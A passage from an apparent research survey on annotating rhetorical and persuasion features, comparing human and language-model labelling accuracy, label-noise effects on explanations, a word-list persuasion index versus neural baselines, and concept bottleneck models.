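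They then built RhetAnn, a web application that displays a sentence and a feature, with definitions and examples of all the feature's properties. Annotators click the relevant words in a diagram of the sentence's grammar. They can also see a suggestion and a short explanation from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and were told to verify both. Hamilton and colleagues do not report how long a sentence took with RhetAnn.

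Three linguists from a professional annotation firm first labelled ten sentences and discussed their differences, which were mostly about how many words to select. Each then independently labelled the same 350 sentences, a sample from the Propaganda Techniques Corpus balanced across its eighteen techniques. The researchers expected low agreement and would have liked more annotators, but could only have afforded them by having fewer sentences labelled.

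### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who label almost nothing as metaphor will agree on most sentences even if they never find the same metaphor. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, give the formula in words:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement is how often two labels for the same text differ. The expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from all the labels in the study would differ. As with Cohen's kappa, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance level, and a negative value means people disagreed more than chance would predict. A common rule of thumb is that the value should be at least 0.67, and preferably 0.80.

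Suppose two annotators each find metaphors in 10 of 100 sentences, with 5 sentences in common. They disagree on 10 sentences, an observed disagreement of 0.10. Of their 200 labels, 20 are "yes", so two labels drawn at random differ with probability 0.18, and alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.18, or about 0.45. If each had found metaphors in 50 sentences and they still disagreed on 10, the expected disagreement would be 0.50 and alpha would be 0.80. The annotators agree on 90% of sentences in both cases, but alpha is lower when the feature is rare because most of the agreement is that it is absent, which is likely by chance.

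In the rhetoric study, alpha ranged from −0.10 to 0.52, with a median of about 0.29. It was below zero for three of the 22 features. The last column of the table gives the share of labelled sentences for which all three linguists chose exactly the same properties.

| Feature | Examples of properties | Alpha | Identical labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases built on nouns | Appositives, absolute constructions | 0.52 | 24% |
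| Tense | Present, past, future | 0.48 | 45% |
| Mood | Indicative, imperative | 0.46 | 85% |
| Verb choices | Negation, nominalisation | 0.41 | 18% |
| Tropes | Metaphor, irony | 0.22 | 7% |
| Parallelism | Repeated grammatical structure | 0.04 | 1% |
| Emphasis | By position, by inversion | −0.02 | 31% |
| Language of origin | Old English, Norman French, Latin or Greek | −0.10 | 4% |

Mood has a modest alpha despite 85% identical labels, probably because most sentences in news articles are plain statements. The scoring was also strict. If one linguist chose "negation" and "modality" for a sentence and another chose only "modality", that counted as complete disagreement. But agreement on tropes is still only 0.11 on a measure that gives credit for partial overlap, so the linguists did tend to find different figures of speech.

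### Accuracy where the experts agreed

To measure accuracy, Hamilton and colleagues sampled, for each feature, 30 examples that all three linguists had labelled the same way, and worked out the correct labels themselves. They left out two features that existing software can extract and one that was too rare.

| Annotator | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linguists, where all three agreed | 83% |
| GPT-4, asked about a whole feature at once | 56% |
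| GPT-4, asked about each property separately | 51% |
| GPT-3.5, asked about a whole feature at once | 11% |
| GPT-3.5, asked about each property separately | 39% |
| GPT-3.5 after fine-tuning | 53% |

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on examples of the task, gave poor results with small sets of carefully checked examples, although OpenAI recommended them at the time. The researchers got their 53% from much larger sets based on the linguists' majority votes, even though many of those votes were wrong. The overall figures for the linguists and the first version of GPT-4 look slightly high, since the study's scores for individual features average 78% and 50% respectively.

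The comparison makes the linguists look more accurate than they were because it excludes every sentence on which they disagreed. If those sentences had a right answer, at least one linguist got each of them wrong. The effect can be large. If three annotators answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 63% of the time, all three are right in 25% of cases and all three are wrong in 5%, so they are right in 83% of the cases where they agree. The individual linguists' accuracy is unknown, and 83% is not an estimate of it. For tropes, only 7% of sentences had unanimous labels. *CLAIM* (2025), a study of manipulation in courtroom dialogues, similarly tries to include only dialogues with majority consensus.

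GPT-4 may also have benefited, because sentences that three people label identically are probably easier than average. The linguists could see GPT-4's suggestions, so some of their unanimous labels may have come from it. The 27-point gap is therefore hard to interpret in either direction.

The researchers also read about 600 of GPT's explanations to find out what went wrong, and sorted the errors into types:

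- **Confounding:** the answer names one property, but the explanation uses the definition of another.
- **Over-generalising:** the explanation replaces the supplied definition with a new one, usually broader.
- **Hallucinating:** the explanation refers to something that is not in the sentence.
- **Greedy answering:** the answer lists properties when none apply.
- **Other errors:** the answer is simply wrong or implausible.

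Asking about one property at a time deals with confounding and greedy answering, but it did not raise GPT-4's overall accuracy. Taking a majority vote over three answers did not help either. GPT-4 gave the same answer all three times for 85% of the sentences with tropes, so its mistakes tended to repeat, and voting cannot correct repeated mistakes.

### The price of 20,000 sentences

Hamilton and colleagues estimated that labelling the corpus of about 20,000 sentences would cost $90,000 with three experts, $20,000 with GPT-4 and $2,000 with the fine-tuned model. The expert estimate is based on paying each expert $1.50 per sentence. At $15 an hour, that pays for six minutes, or about 16 seconds per feature. The spreadsheet trial implied two hours per sentence, so RhetAnn would have had to make the annotators about twenty times faster to match the estimate. If it had only halved the time, three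 experts would have cost $900,000 at that wage.

Much simpler labels also take time. In *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection*, annotators took an average of 152 seconds to assign a tweet one broad category and one propaganda technique. Even checking a language model's output is slow. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion between AI agents, people took 10 to 40 minutes to check each transcript. The study paid them £3 to £8 per transcript, with top-ups to reach £12.71 an hour.

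The estimates for language models are now too high. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, paid about $500 per 1,000 texts for crowdworkers and $3.60 for OpenAI's o3-mini. At o3-mini's price, asking about each of 22 features in 20,000 sentences would take 440,000 requests and cost about $1,600, less than the fine-tuned model was expected to cost in 2024. This estimate is rough because the prices come from finding errors in texts such as weather forecasts and phone descriptions. Open models can run on a researcher's own computers, with no fee per request.

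The 2024 study did not test whether the features improve propaganda detection. Labelling nominalised verbs, for example, might not make a detector more accurate. If the features don't help, the money spent on labelling them paid only for a description of the corpus, and they don't belong in an explanation of why a sentence is propaganda.

### What label errors do to an explanation

Suppose that metaphor does predict propaganda, but that some of the labels are wrong. Let x be 1 if a sentence contains a metaphor and −1 if it does not, with each value equally common, and let y be the verdict, propaganda or not. Each label for x is flipped with probability e, regardless of y. The average label for a sentence with true value x is then (1 − e)x − ex = (1 − 2e)x, so the covariance between the labels and the verdict is 1 − 2e times the true covariance. The flipped labels are still half 1 and half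 −1, so their spread stays the same, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor:

corr(label, y) = (1 − 2e) · corr(x, y)

If 20% of the labels are wrong, 60% of the correlation is left. At 50%, the labels are pure noise and nothing is left.

Labelling errors do more damage when a feature is rare. If 100 sentences out of 1,000 contain a metaphor and 20% of the labels are wrong, 80 of those sentences are correctly marked as containing one, but so are 180 of the other 900, incorrectly. About 41% of the feature's original correlation remains. Only 31% of the 260 marked sentences contain a metaphor, so the explanation "flagged because it contains a metaphor" would be false for more than two thirds of them.

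Errors in one feature also distort the weights of others. Suppose only metaphor predicts propaganda, and exclamation marks merely tend to appear in the same sentences, with a correlation of 0.5. With perfect labels, a linear regression gives exclamation marks a weight of zero. If metaphor is balanced as before and 20% of its labels are wrong, its weight falls to about half the correct value, and exclamation marks, which software can count exactly, get a weight of about 35% of that value. The contributions would still sum to the model's score, but the table would wrongly present exclamation marks as a reason a sentence is propaganda.

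Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a similar effect in image recognition. They trained models to recognise bird species from concepts such as back colour, and flipped each concept label in the training data with a fixed probability. For one species, the most important concepts largely kept their ranking at 20% noise, but at 40% some of them had hardly any weight and irrelevant concepts had gained a lot. Accuracy at naming 200 species fell from 74% to 4%. Even when every concept was corrected to its true value after training, the model trained on the noisiest labels got only 53% of the birds right. A yes-or-no propaganda detector has an easier task and would not lose as much accuracy, but its weights could shift in the same way.

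Assuming that a language model's labelling errors are random flips is optimistic, because the errors may depend on the kind of text. Suppose that 20% of both propaganda and clean sentences contain metaphors, and that a model detects all of these but also wrongly reports metaphors in 30% of the propaganda sentences without one and 10% of the clean sentences without one. It will report metaphors in 44% of propaganda sentences and 28% of clean ones. A classifier trained on these labels would learn that metaphor is a sign of propaganda, although it is not.

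Researchers who label text with language models can draw false conclusions without noticing. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 18 language models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, many about whether one group of texts has more of some property than another. Labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses. Most of these errors were failures to detect a real effect. For avoiding false positives, 100 labels from people worked better than 100,000 from language models, so a small expert-labelled sample is worth paying for even when a model labels everything else.

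### Newer models, finer distinctions

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and newer models do better on many labelling tasks. Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 language models and three PhD students the same instructions for 14 yes-or-no tasks from political science. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the students. On the other seven, the students' alpha was 0.28 and the models' ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.66 between two people who labelled persuasion strategies, while GPT-5.1 had a kappa of 0.57 with one of them and 0.74 with the other.

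Agreement with people is a low standard when people hardly agree with each other, and fine distinctions remain difficult. Kasner and colleagues tested six models on marking the eighteen techniques in the same propaganda corpus. The best scored 0.16 on the gamma measure, compared with 0.31 among the original annotators. The researchers also checked a sample of the models' annotations of propaganda and of errors in generated text. They judged about half the labels, and about half the reasons given for them, fully correct. In *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) asked five models to sort sentences into just six broad persuasion strategies, without training examples, and got F1 scores between 0.25 and 0.40. The models were small or inexpensive, so these are not the best results possible with 2026 technology.

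Studies in which people check the models' labels report higher figures. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) used three open models to label 10,600 messages from conversations about charity, choosing from 41 strategies. An expert who was shown 100 of the main model's labels confirmed 84. But accepting a proposed label is easier than producing it independently, and the three models all chose the same strategy for only 34% of messages. One model found guilt induction in 104 conversations and the others in 35 and 36, with 16 in common. The meaning of a "guilt induction" feature would therefore depend on which model measured it.

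In *Inter-Agent Influence*, annotators judged 76% of a language model's persuasion labels correct. For three of the techniques, the model tended to follow the examples in its instructions rather than the somewhat narrower definitions. This resembles the 2024 over-generalising, though here the instructions were partly the cause. *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) used human annotators for traditional figures of speech because Claude and GPT-4o often confused similes with metaphors.

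None of these studies used the 22 features, so they don't provide a new figure to replace the 56%. They suggest that someone repeating the work today could get model labels for far less than $20,000, probably with better accuracy, but would still have to check each feature separately. The fine-tuned model's 2024 accuracies ranged from 7% for lexical fields (such as abstract or concrete words) to 97% for phrases built on verbs, so the average is a poor guide to the accuracy for any one feature.

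### Bad labels or no right answer?

Low agreement can mean that annotators are careless or badly instructed, or that a feature has no single right answer. In the first case, better instructions sometimes help. Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions and added rules for mixed cases for one of their tasks, deciding whether a text is about an adversary's domestic politics, and the students' alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Sen and Chowdhury (2026), in *BanglaRhet*, first labelled a pilot sample of Bangla political speech together until their disagreements settled down, and later reached a kappa of 0.67 for rhetorical techniques and 0.71 for persuasion techniques. They also allowed only one label per passage, which makes agreement easier but loses any second technique.

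The worst score in the rhetoric study, for "language of origin", also looks like a problem with the question. An English sentence usually mixes words of Old English, French and Latin origin, and the linguists had to decide which of them mattered. The origin of each word should be one of the least subjective features, since dictionaries record it. Hamilton and colleagues plan to leave this feature to software, which can look up every word.

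Other disagreements are harder to attribute to the instructions. In the political science study, two randomly chosen language models gave a text different labels about 8% of the time when the three students agreed on it, and about 24% of the time when the students were split. This pattern suggests that the texts, or the rules for judging them, allow more than one reading. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports reasonable disagreements even among three communication experts, and concludes that researchers should not treat expert labels as ground truth.

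Irony is an obvious candidate for this treatment, since it depends on what the writer meant. So is *correctio*, or epanorthosis, a self-correction made for effect and one of the properties in the 2024 list. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) and a second annotator labelled 206 Italian passages for it, and their kappa was only 0.35. Five students who labelled manipulation in dialogues for *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) reached 0.43. They found shaming fairly easy to label but struggled with feigned innocence, which requires judging what a speaker knows.

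In the rhetoric study, even when all three trained linguists agreed on a label, the researchers judged it correct only 30% of the time for figures of word choice and 38% for lexical fields. The linguists may have made the same mistake, perhaps because they had all seen the same suggestion from GPT-4. Or they may have read the definitions differently from the researchers, in which case "accuracy" measures only agreement with the researchers' reading. The study's data cannot show which explanation is correct.

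Using language models as annotators can hide disagreement, because one model asked repeatedly will seem far more certain than a group of people. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that using them for contested labels risks losing the information in human disagreement. In *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection*, agreement on propaganda techniques (alpha) was 0.12 when three people worked unaided and 0.59 when annotators saw a model's suggestions, and the time per tweet fell from 152 to 41 seconds. The suggestions may have helped people notice things they would have missed, or simply led them to the same answer. The two rounds also used different tweets and partly different annotators, which may account for some of the improvement.

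One remedy is to report the uncertainty. If 20 of an article's 100 sentences are clearly ironic and another 15 might be, the method Nakamura and colleagues propose would put the share of ironic sentences between 20% and 35%. A detector could calculate its verdict at both ends of the range and cite irony as a reason only if the explanation holds at both. Another remedy is to replace judgement with a mechanical rule, such as counting words from a fixed list. Two people who apply such a rule will always agree, but Nakamura and colleagues caution that it usually measures the intended concept less well.

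## A word-list index of persuasion compared with RoBERTa and GPT-4o

Once word lists exist, counting their words in a text takes almost no effort, and software does it the same way every time. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, built 55 features largely in this way and compared a classifier that uses them with two neural language models. The classifier predicts whether an argument persuades people, not whether it is manipulative. But the comparison does test whether a readable model can match a neural network on text, which Rudin's examples left open.

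### From words to scores

The index has 15 dimensions, which the researchers sort under Aristotle's three kinds of appeal.

| Appeal | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Logos (reasoning) | Evidence, logic and cohesion, argumentation, specificity, opponent's view |
| Ethos (credibility) | Authority and credibility, politeness, commitment, style |
| Pathos (emotion) | Sentiment, impact, engagement, reciprocity, scarcity and urgency, propaganda |

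Each dimension is the average of two to nine sub-features. For most sub-features, the researchers wrote a short word list based on theories of persuasion, had the language model GPT-5.4-mini propose additions, and removed the bad ones. Three of the researchers independently judged 218 of the proposals, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.56. Other sub-features use published lists of emotional words or simple patterns that match, for example, any number or web address.

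For a typical sub-feature, the software counts the matches per 100 words, r, and calculates

score = 1 − e^(−kr), with k = 0.5

Two matches per 100 words give a score of 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. Four give 0.86 and eight give 0.98, so each further match adds less. Some rarer signals score 1 if they occur and 0 otherwise.

One of the study's examples has 11 words: "Because the rate is fixed, your monthly payment will not increase." If "because" is the only match for the sub-feature "structural reasoning", r is 9.1 and the score is 0.99. The other half of the logic dimension, which covers words such as "however" and "moreover" and repeated content words, has no matches, so the dimension scores about 0.49. A single "because" would score 0.63 for structural reasoning in a 50-word argument and 0.39 in a 100-word one. In very short texts, the score therefore depends mostly on whether a listed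 word occurs at all.

Anyone can trace such a score back to the words that produced it, which is an advantage over a neural network. But the lists share many words. "Because" also counts towards argumentation. "Must" counts towards argumentation, sentiment and politeness, where it is treated as a sign of a domineering tone. "According to" counts towards evidence, authority and propaganda, so citing a source raises the propaganda score.

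To check whether the scores measure what their names suggest, Gong and colleagues paired high-scoring texts with low-scoring ones for each dimension. An annotator who could not see the scores judged which text showed more of that quality, and agreed with the index in 249 of 289 pairs (86.2%), where guessing would give 50%. Agreement was perfect for politeness, sentiment and style, 85% for propaganda and 65% for specificity. Opponent's view had only nine pairs because few texts scored high enough, and the annotator agreed with the index on five of them. The test is fairly easy because it compares texts from opposite ends of the scale, so it doesn't show how accurate middling scores are. It also depends on one person's judgement.

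The researchers also split each word list in half at random and scored 1,052 arguments with each half. They report correlations of 0.90 for sub-features and 0.97 for dimensions, but these compare averages over all the arguments, so they show only that a kind of word that is common according to one half of its list is also common according to the other. The two halves agreed much less on individual arguments. The median correlation was about 0.15 over 30 sub-features, and zero for the signs of logical distortion, such as straw man and whataboutism. A short text's score thus depends heavily on which words made it onto the list, though this is not necessarily a fault, because a writer who uses "because" may not need "therefore".

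### Accuracy tells a different story from F1

Gong and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the 55 sub-features, using four existing datasets:

- **UKP:** crowdworkers chose the more convincing of two short arguments for the same side of an online debate.
- **ChangeMyView:** users of a Reddit forum marked replies that had changed their minds.
- **IBM:** annotators judged which of two arguments was better.
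- **Anthropic:** people rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument, which counted as persuasive if the rating rose by more than one point.

For the two datasets of pairs, the regression subtracts the second argument's scores from the first's and predicts whether the first argument wins. The researchers compared it with RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT that they trained on the same data, and GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that they gave only a short instruction. The RoBERTa figures are averages over ten training runs. The last column gives the best score possible from giving the same answer every time, which for F1 means always answering "yes". The shares of positive texts used to calculate that column were derived from the published results of the individual runs.

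| Dataset | Measure | Index | RoBERTa | GPT-4o | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKP | Accuracy | 77.5% | 69.7% | 85.5% | 51.5% |
| | F1 | 0.768 | 0.690 | 0.842 | 0.653 |
| ChangeMyView | Accuracy | 58.5% | 51.0% | 52.8% | 52.3% |
| | F1 | 0.588 | 0.528 | 0.492 | 0.687 |
| IBM | Accuracy | 59.0% | 54.3% | 65.0% | 50.8% |
| | F1 | 0.590 | 0.440 | 0.586 | 0.660 |
| Anthropic | Accuracy | 53.3% | 54.0% | 32.8% | 67.2% |
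| | F1 | 0.432 | 0.333 | 0.490 | 0.494 |

The index and GPT-4o each have the highest F1 score on two datasets. Gong and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between interpretability and performance is smaller than often assumed. They caution that their neural baselines are simple, and they present the results as evidence that the features are predictive rather than as a claim of record performance.

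F1 is a poor basis for this conclusion. On ChangeMyView and IBM, the always-yes rule has a higher F1 than all three models, and even than the best of the ten RoBERTa runs. On the Anthropic data, GPT-4o has the highest F1 of the three models because it labelled nearly every argument persuasive. Its published precision, recall and accuracy imply 769 of 777, and its F1 is still slightly below that of the always-yes rule.

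F1 is also a problem for pairs because its positive class is "the first argument wins", and which argument comes first is arbitrary. On IBM, the index leads GPT-4o by 0.590 to 0.586. With "the second argument wins" as the positive class, the same predictions give the index 0.590 and GPT-4o about 0.697. Accuracy does not depend on this choice, and GPT-4o's is six points higher, although with 400 test pairs the difference is not quite statistically significant.

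Accuracy also shows more clearly how much the index can predict. The index beats the constant answer by 26 points on UKP, 8 on IBM and 6 on ChangeMyView, which is too much to be due to chance. On the Anthropic data, it does much worse than always answering "not persuasive", partly because the training deliberately gave extra weight to the rarer class. That weighting catches more persuasive arguments but also produces more false positives. A fairer measure averages the accuracy on persuasive and unpersuasive arguments. On that measure, the index scores about 53.5%, compared with 50% for any rule that ignores the text, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

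### How good were the neural baselines?

The RoBERTa average on UKP combines successful and failed runs. Four of the ten runs were between 79% and 85% accurate, all better than the index. Two reached about 77%, and the other four got between 52% and 59%, not far from guessing. The runs differed only in their random seed, which affects the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Anyone building a real detector would check the runs on held-out data and discard the failures.

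The researchers did not tune RoBERTa's training settings. They trained it for two passes through the data and cut every text off after 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), so RoBERTa did not receive the end of longer ChangeMyView replies, while the index counted words throughout. They also seem to have used only a sample of the pairs. They report 1,600 training pairs for the UKP regression, although the collection has 11,650, and a large network would probably gain more from the extra examples than a regression with 55 weights.

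GPT-4o had a different difficulty on ChangeMyView and the Anthropic data, where it was asked whether a text was persuasive but the label recorded whether the text had changed a particular person's mind. A good argument can easily fail to do that. On UKP, the instruction closely matched the question the crowdworkers had answered, and GPT-4o was right 85.5% of the time without any training examples.

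Earlier work on UKP also favours neural networks. *Which argument is more convincing?* (Habernal and Gurevych, 2016) introduced the dataset and reported 78% accuracy for a support vector machine with many hand-made features and 76% for a neural network. Gong and colleagues consider their index on a par with this. But Habernal and Gurevych tested their models on debate topics absent from the training data, which is harder, while Gong and colleagues divided individual pairs between training and test, so both sets contain the same topics and often the same arguments. *Length, Interchangeability, and External Knowledge* (Potash, Bhattacharya and Rumshisky, 2017) improved on the 2016 results, reporting 82.5% accuracy for a simple network that adds up word embeddings. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), a classifier based on BERT beat every earlier method tried on a filtered version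 of the pairs.

On UKP, where the text gives good evidence of which argument wins, the index is about eight points behind GPT-4o and seven behind the best RoBERTa run. Some users would accept that loss in return for a model they can read. ChangeMyView is the only dataset on which the index has a clear lead in accuracy, at 58.5% against 55% for the best RoBERTa run. With accuracy this low, the lead is weak evidence of how the index would compare with a well-trained network. The task is hard partly because persuasion also depends on the reader's existing views and the writer's reputation, as Gong and colleagues acknowledge, and no detector can recover these from the text alone.

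### Equal predictions, different reasons

The index uses logistic regression, so each weight shows exactly how the model uses a feature, which makes the weights a faithful explanation of the model. A weight does not necessarily show how important the feature is for persuasion, because several sets of weights can give the same predictions.

Suppose a model has only two features, logic and argumentation. Both scores depend almost entirely on words such as "because", so they are nearly always equal. In one argument, both are 0.8. The table shows four possible pairs of weights.

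| Weights for logic and argumentation | Contribution of logic | Contribution of argumentation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 and −2 | 2.4 | −1.6 | 0.8 |

All four models give the same score to this argument, and to any text in which the two features are equal, but their explanations differ. The first attributes the score only to logic, the second only to argumentation, and the third to both. According to the fourth, argumentation makes the text less persuasive. Each explanation is faithful to its own model. The models' scores differ only for texts in which the features differ. If logic were 0.8 and argumentation 0, the scores would be 0.8, 0, 0.4 and 2.4. Such texts are rare in the training data, so the data provide little evidence about which model is right.

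Gong and colleagues penalised the sum of the squared weights. The four sums are 1, 1, 0.5 and 13, so the penalty favours equal weights. This makes the weights more stable, but the equal split comes from the penalty, not from evidence about persuasion. With a third copy of the feature, each copy would get a weight of one third, and a reader who looked at only one would think the feature less important than before.

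This problem is common. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) suggests that adding near-copies of useful features tends to enlarge the Rashomon set of about equally accurate models. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) cites earlier findings that a feature's importance can vary widely within that set. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a proof that, when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In its survey of 77 public datasets, 92% contained a pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5, and attributions were unstable in 68%. The result concerns sets of comparable models, so it doesn't make the explanation of one fixed model false. But explanations can differ when someone retrains the model or compares it with another, so a post that the platform once flagged for its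 "logic" might now be flagged for its "argumentation".

### Overlapping dimensions and text length

Gong and colleagues measured how much the 15 dimensions overlap by calculating a variance inflation factor for each. This factor equals 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a dimension's variation that the other dimensions can predict. The median was 3.4. By a common rule, values above 10 are a problem, and style (27.4), sentiment (22.6) and logic (14.1) all exceeded that. The other dimensions predict about 96% of the variation in style.

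This much overlap should make the standard error of style's weight about five times as large as it would be without overlap. But the published standard error is 0.069, only slightly more than the 0.060 for commitment, which overlaps with almost nothing. The overlap figures may describe single arguments, whereas the regression uses differences between two arguments. The 15 weights for UKP may therefore be steadier than the overlap suggests.

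The larger difficulty is that these 15 weights don't come from the model that reached 77.5% accuracy on UKP. Gong and colleagues base their interpretation on a regression that uses only the dimension averages, and its accuracy on UKP is 69.0%, 8.5 points lower. The more accurate model is also a simple regression, but it uses all 55 sub-features and is harder to summarise.

The two models also rank the dimensions differently. In the smaller one, evidence and logic have the largest weights on UKP, 0.49 each. Removing either dimension from the larger model and retraining it hardly changed its AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. The AUC went from 0.8580 to 0.8578 without evidence and to 0.8585 without logic. The remaining sub-features presumably carry much of the same information.

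Removing style lowered the AUC by 0.028, more than removing any other dimension, and nearly all of the drop was due to one sub-feature, text length. Potash and colleagues had already found that length is a strong predictor on this dataset. When they ranked arguments by convincingness using length alone, the correlation with the ranking derived from the crowdworkers' choices was 0.425, compared with 0.402 for the 2016 support vector machine with all its features.

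Length is partly a valid cue, because a longer argument has more room for the examples, facts and explanations that many crowdworkers mentioned when Habernal and Gurevych asked for their reasons. But a model that rewards length also rewards padding. The IBM researchers paired arguments much closer in length, and all the methods they tried did worse on these pairs than on UKP. The index is 18.5 points less accurate on its IBM data, which probably come from the same collection, than on UKP. Length may account for part of that drop, though the two datasets also differ in other ways.

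### Weights that change with the dataset

The table shows selected weights from the smaller regression. Each weight is the change in the model's score when its dimension rises by one standard deviation.

| Dimension | UKP | ChangeMyView | IBM | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| Logic and cohesion | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment | 0.26 | −0.03 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
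| Commitment | 0.18 | 0.03 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| Specificity | −0.31 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Engagement | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.27 | −0.06 |
| Propaganda | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

Gong and colleagues describe evidence, sentiment and logic as broadly positive predictors. Evidence is clearly positive on three datasets, but logic is clearly positive only on UKP. Commitment, which covers phrases such as "I have already", has a positive weight on UKP and a negative one on IBM, and with standard errors of about 0.06 neither result is likely to be due to chance. Engagement, which includes personal pronouns and questions, has a negative weight on every dataset, but on ChangeMyView and the Anthropic data it is too close to zero to mean much. Specificity also has a negative weight, which contradicts the theory behind that dimension that concrete language persuades. However, the annotator agreed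 with only 65% of the specificity scores, so the problem may be the measurement rather than the theory.

The table omits the largest weight for the Anthropic data, which is 0.94 for opponent's view. Its standard error is 5,583, so the data contain essentially no information about this weight. Someone who saw only the weights would think opponent's view was the most important dimension.

Weights also depend on the topic. On UKP, evidence has a weight of 1.48 in the debate about banning plastic water bottles, politeness has 1.43 in the abortion debate, and scarcity and urgency has 1.18 in a debate about whether to report a spouse who has committed murder. Some of this variation makes sense, since facts may well matter more in an argument about plastic waste. But with 15 weights for each of 16 topics, there are 240 weights, each estimated from a fraction of the data, so some will be large by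 chance. In the IBM data, the weights also differ by side. Authority has a higher weight in arguments that support a proposal, and evidence has a higher weight in arguments that oppose it.

Gong and colleagues interpret these changes as evidence that persuasion depends on the audience and the setting. That may be right, but it limits what we can conclude from an explanation. Their public website can calculate a persuasiveness score using the weights from whichever dataset the user chooses, so a statement of commitment can raise a text's score with one dataset and lower it with another. A platform that used weights from online debates to explain its verdicts on news articles could not be sure that those weights still applied. The dimension scores don't have this problem because they can be used without any weights. A researcher could use them, for example, to check that two versions of a message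 differ in emotion but not in politeness.

### Persuasive is not manipulative

Even correct and stable weights would not explain what makes an argument manipulative, because the index predicts which arguments succeed, and rational persuasion succeeds too. Its largest weights on UKP are for evidence and logic, so a high score may indicate honest argument. The propaganda dimension, which counts loaded words, insults and slogans, has a weight indistinguishable from zero on three datasets and a negative weight on the fourth, where such language lowers the predicted chance of success.

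The labels don't separate honest from dishonest persuasion either. Habernal and Gurevych told their crowdworkers not to judge whether a claim was true. One of their examples is an argument for compulsory physical education that states, without a source, that 112,000 people had died so far in 2011 from lack of exercise. Four of the five crowdworkers preferred it to the competing argument, one of them because it used statistics. The index would also count the number towards evidence, even if the writer had made it up.

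## Letting language models find and score the features

A word list counts "terrorist" the same way in a court report and in an insult. A language model can take the surrounding text into account, and Gong and colleagues suggest that trained classifiers could replace the word lists in their index. Other researchers ask a language model to score texts on features that no word list captures, such as whether a writer mocks an opponent, and give only the scores to a simple classifier. This is called a concept bottleneck because all the classifier's information about a text has to pass through the named scores.

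### Propose, score, classify

Building a concept bottleneck for text takes three steps:

1. A person or a language model proposes concepts, often as questions such as "Does the text mock an opponent?"
2. A language model answers every question for every text, either with yes or no (1 or 0) or with a graded score.
3. A simple classifier, usually logistic regression, learns to predict the label from these answers alone.

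Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, write the last step as

P(y = 1 | x) = σ(θ₀ + θ₁φ₁(x) + … + θ_Kφ_K(x))

Here φₖ(x) is the score of text x on concept k, θₖ is the weight of that concept, and σ is the logistic function. The calculation is the same as with counts of loaded words and cited sources, but a language model produces the scores.

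Early concept bottleneck models needed experts to choose the concepts and label the training data. Language models can do both with little human effort, but a list of concepts written in advance can miss an important one. Feng and colleagues warn that the classifier may then be inaccurate and mislead people about which concepts matter.

One remedy is to revise the feature list after seeing the classifier's mistakes. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write ten yes-or-no features, score 500 texts on them, and replace the features that contributed little. On an emotion task, "presence of exclamation marks" was replaced by a feature about concrete threats, which helps distinguish anger from other emotions. The final features classified emotions with 41.0% accuracy, compared with 38.7% when the same language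 model chose the emotion directly. They were less accurate than direct classification on news topics (81.3% against 89.7%) but more accurate on credit risk (69.0% against 50.7%), because the direct answers labeled about four fifths of borrowers "at risk". Each test set had only 100 examples, so the small lead on emotions is weak evidence of a real difference, even averaged over three test sets.

### Comparing texts in pairs

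Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, find features by showing a language model two texts and asking how they differ. The model describes each difference in its own words and identifies which text has more of that quality. A second language model then groups thousands of these descriptions into a shared list of features, so that "gives examples" and "uses specific cases" count as the same feature.

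These answers depend on the language model's habits as well as on the texts. It may mention grammar at every opportunity, or favour whichever text comes first. The researchers therefore fit a statistical model in which every text has a hidden score on every feature. Let Δ be the first text's score on a feature minus the second's. The probability that the language model cites the feature at all is

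P(cited) = σ(f(Δ) + γ), with f(Δ) = log(e^Δ + e^(−Δ))

The function f grows with the size of the gap, whichever text is ahead, so a larger difference makes a citation more likely. The constant γ is different for each feature and captures how readily the language model mentions it. If the language model does cite the feature, the probability that it names the first text as the stronger one is

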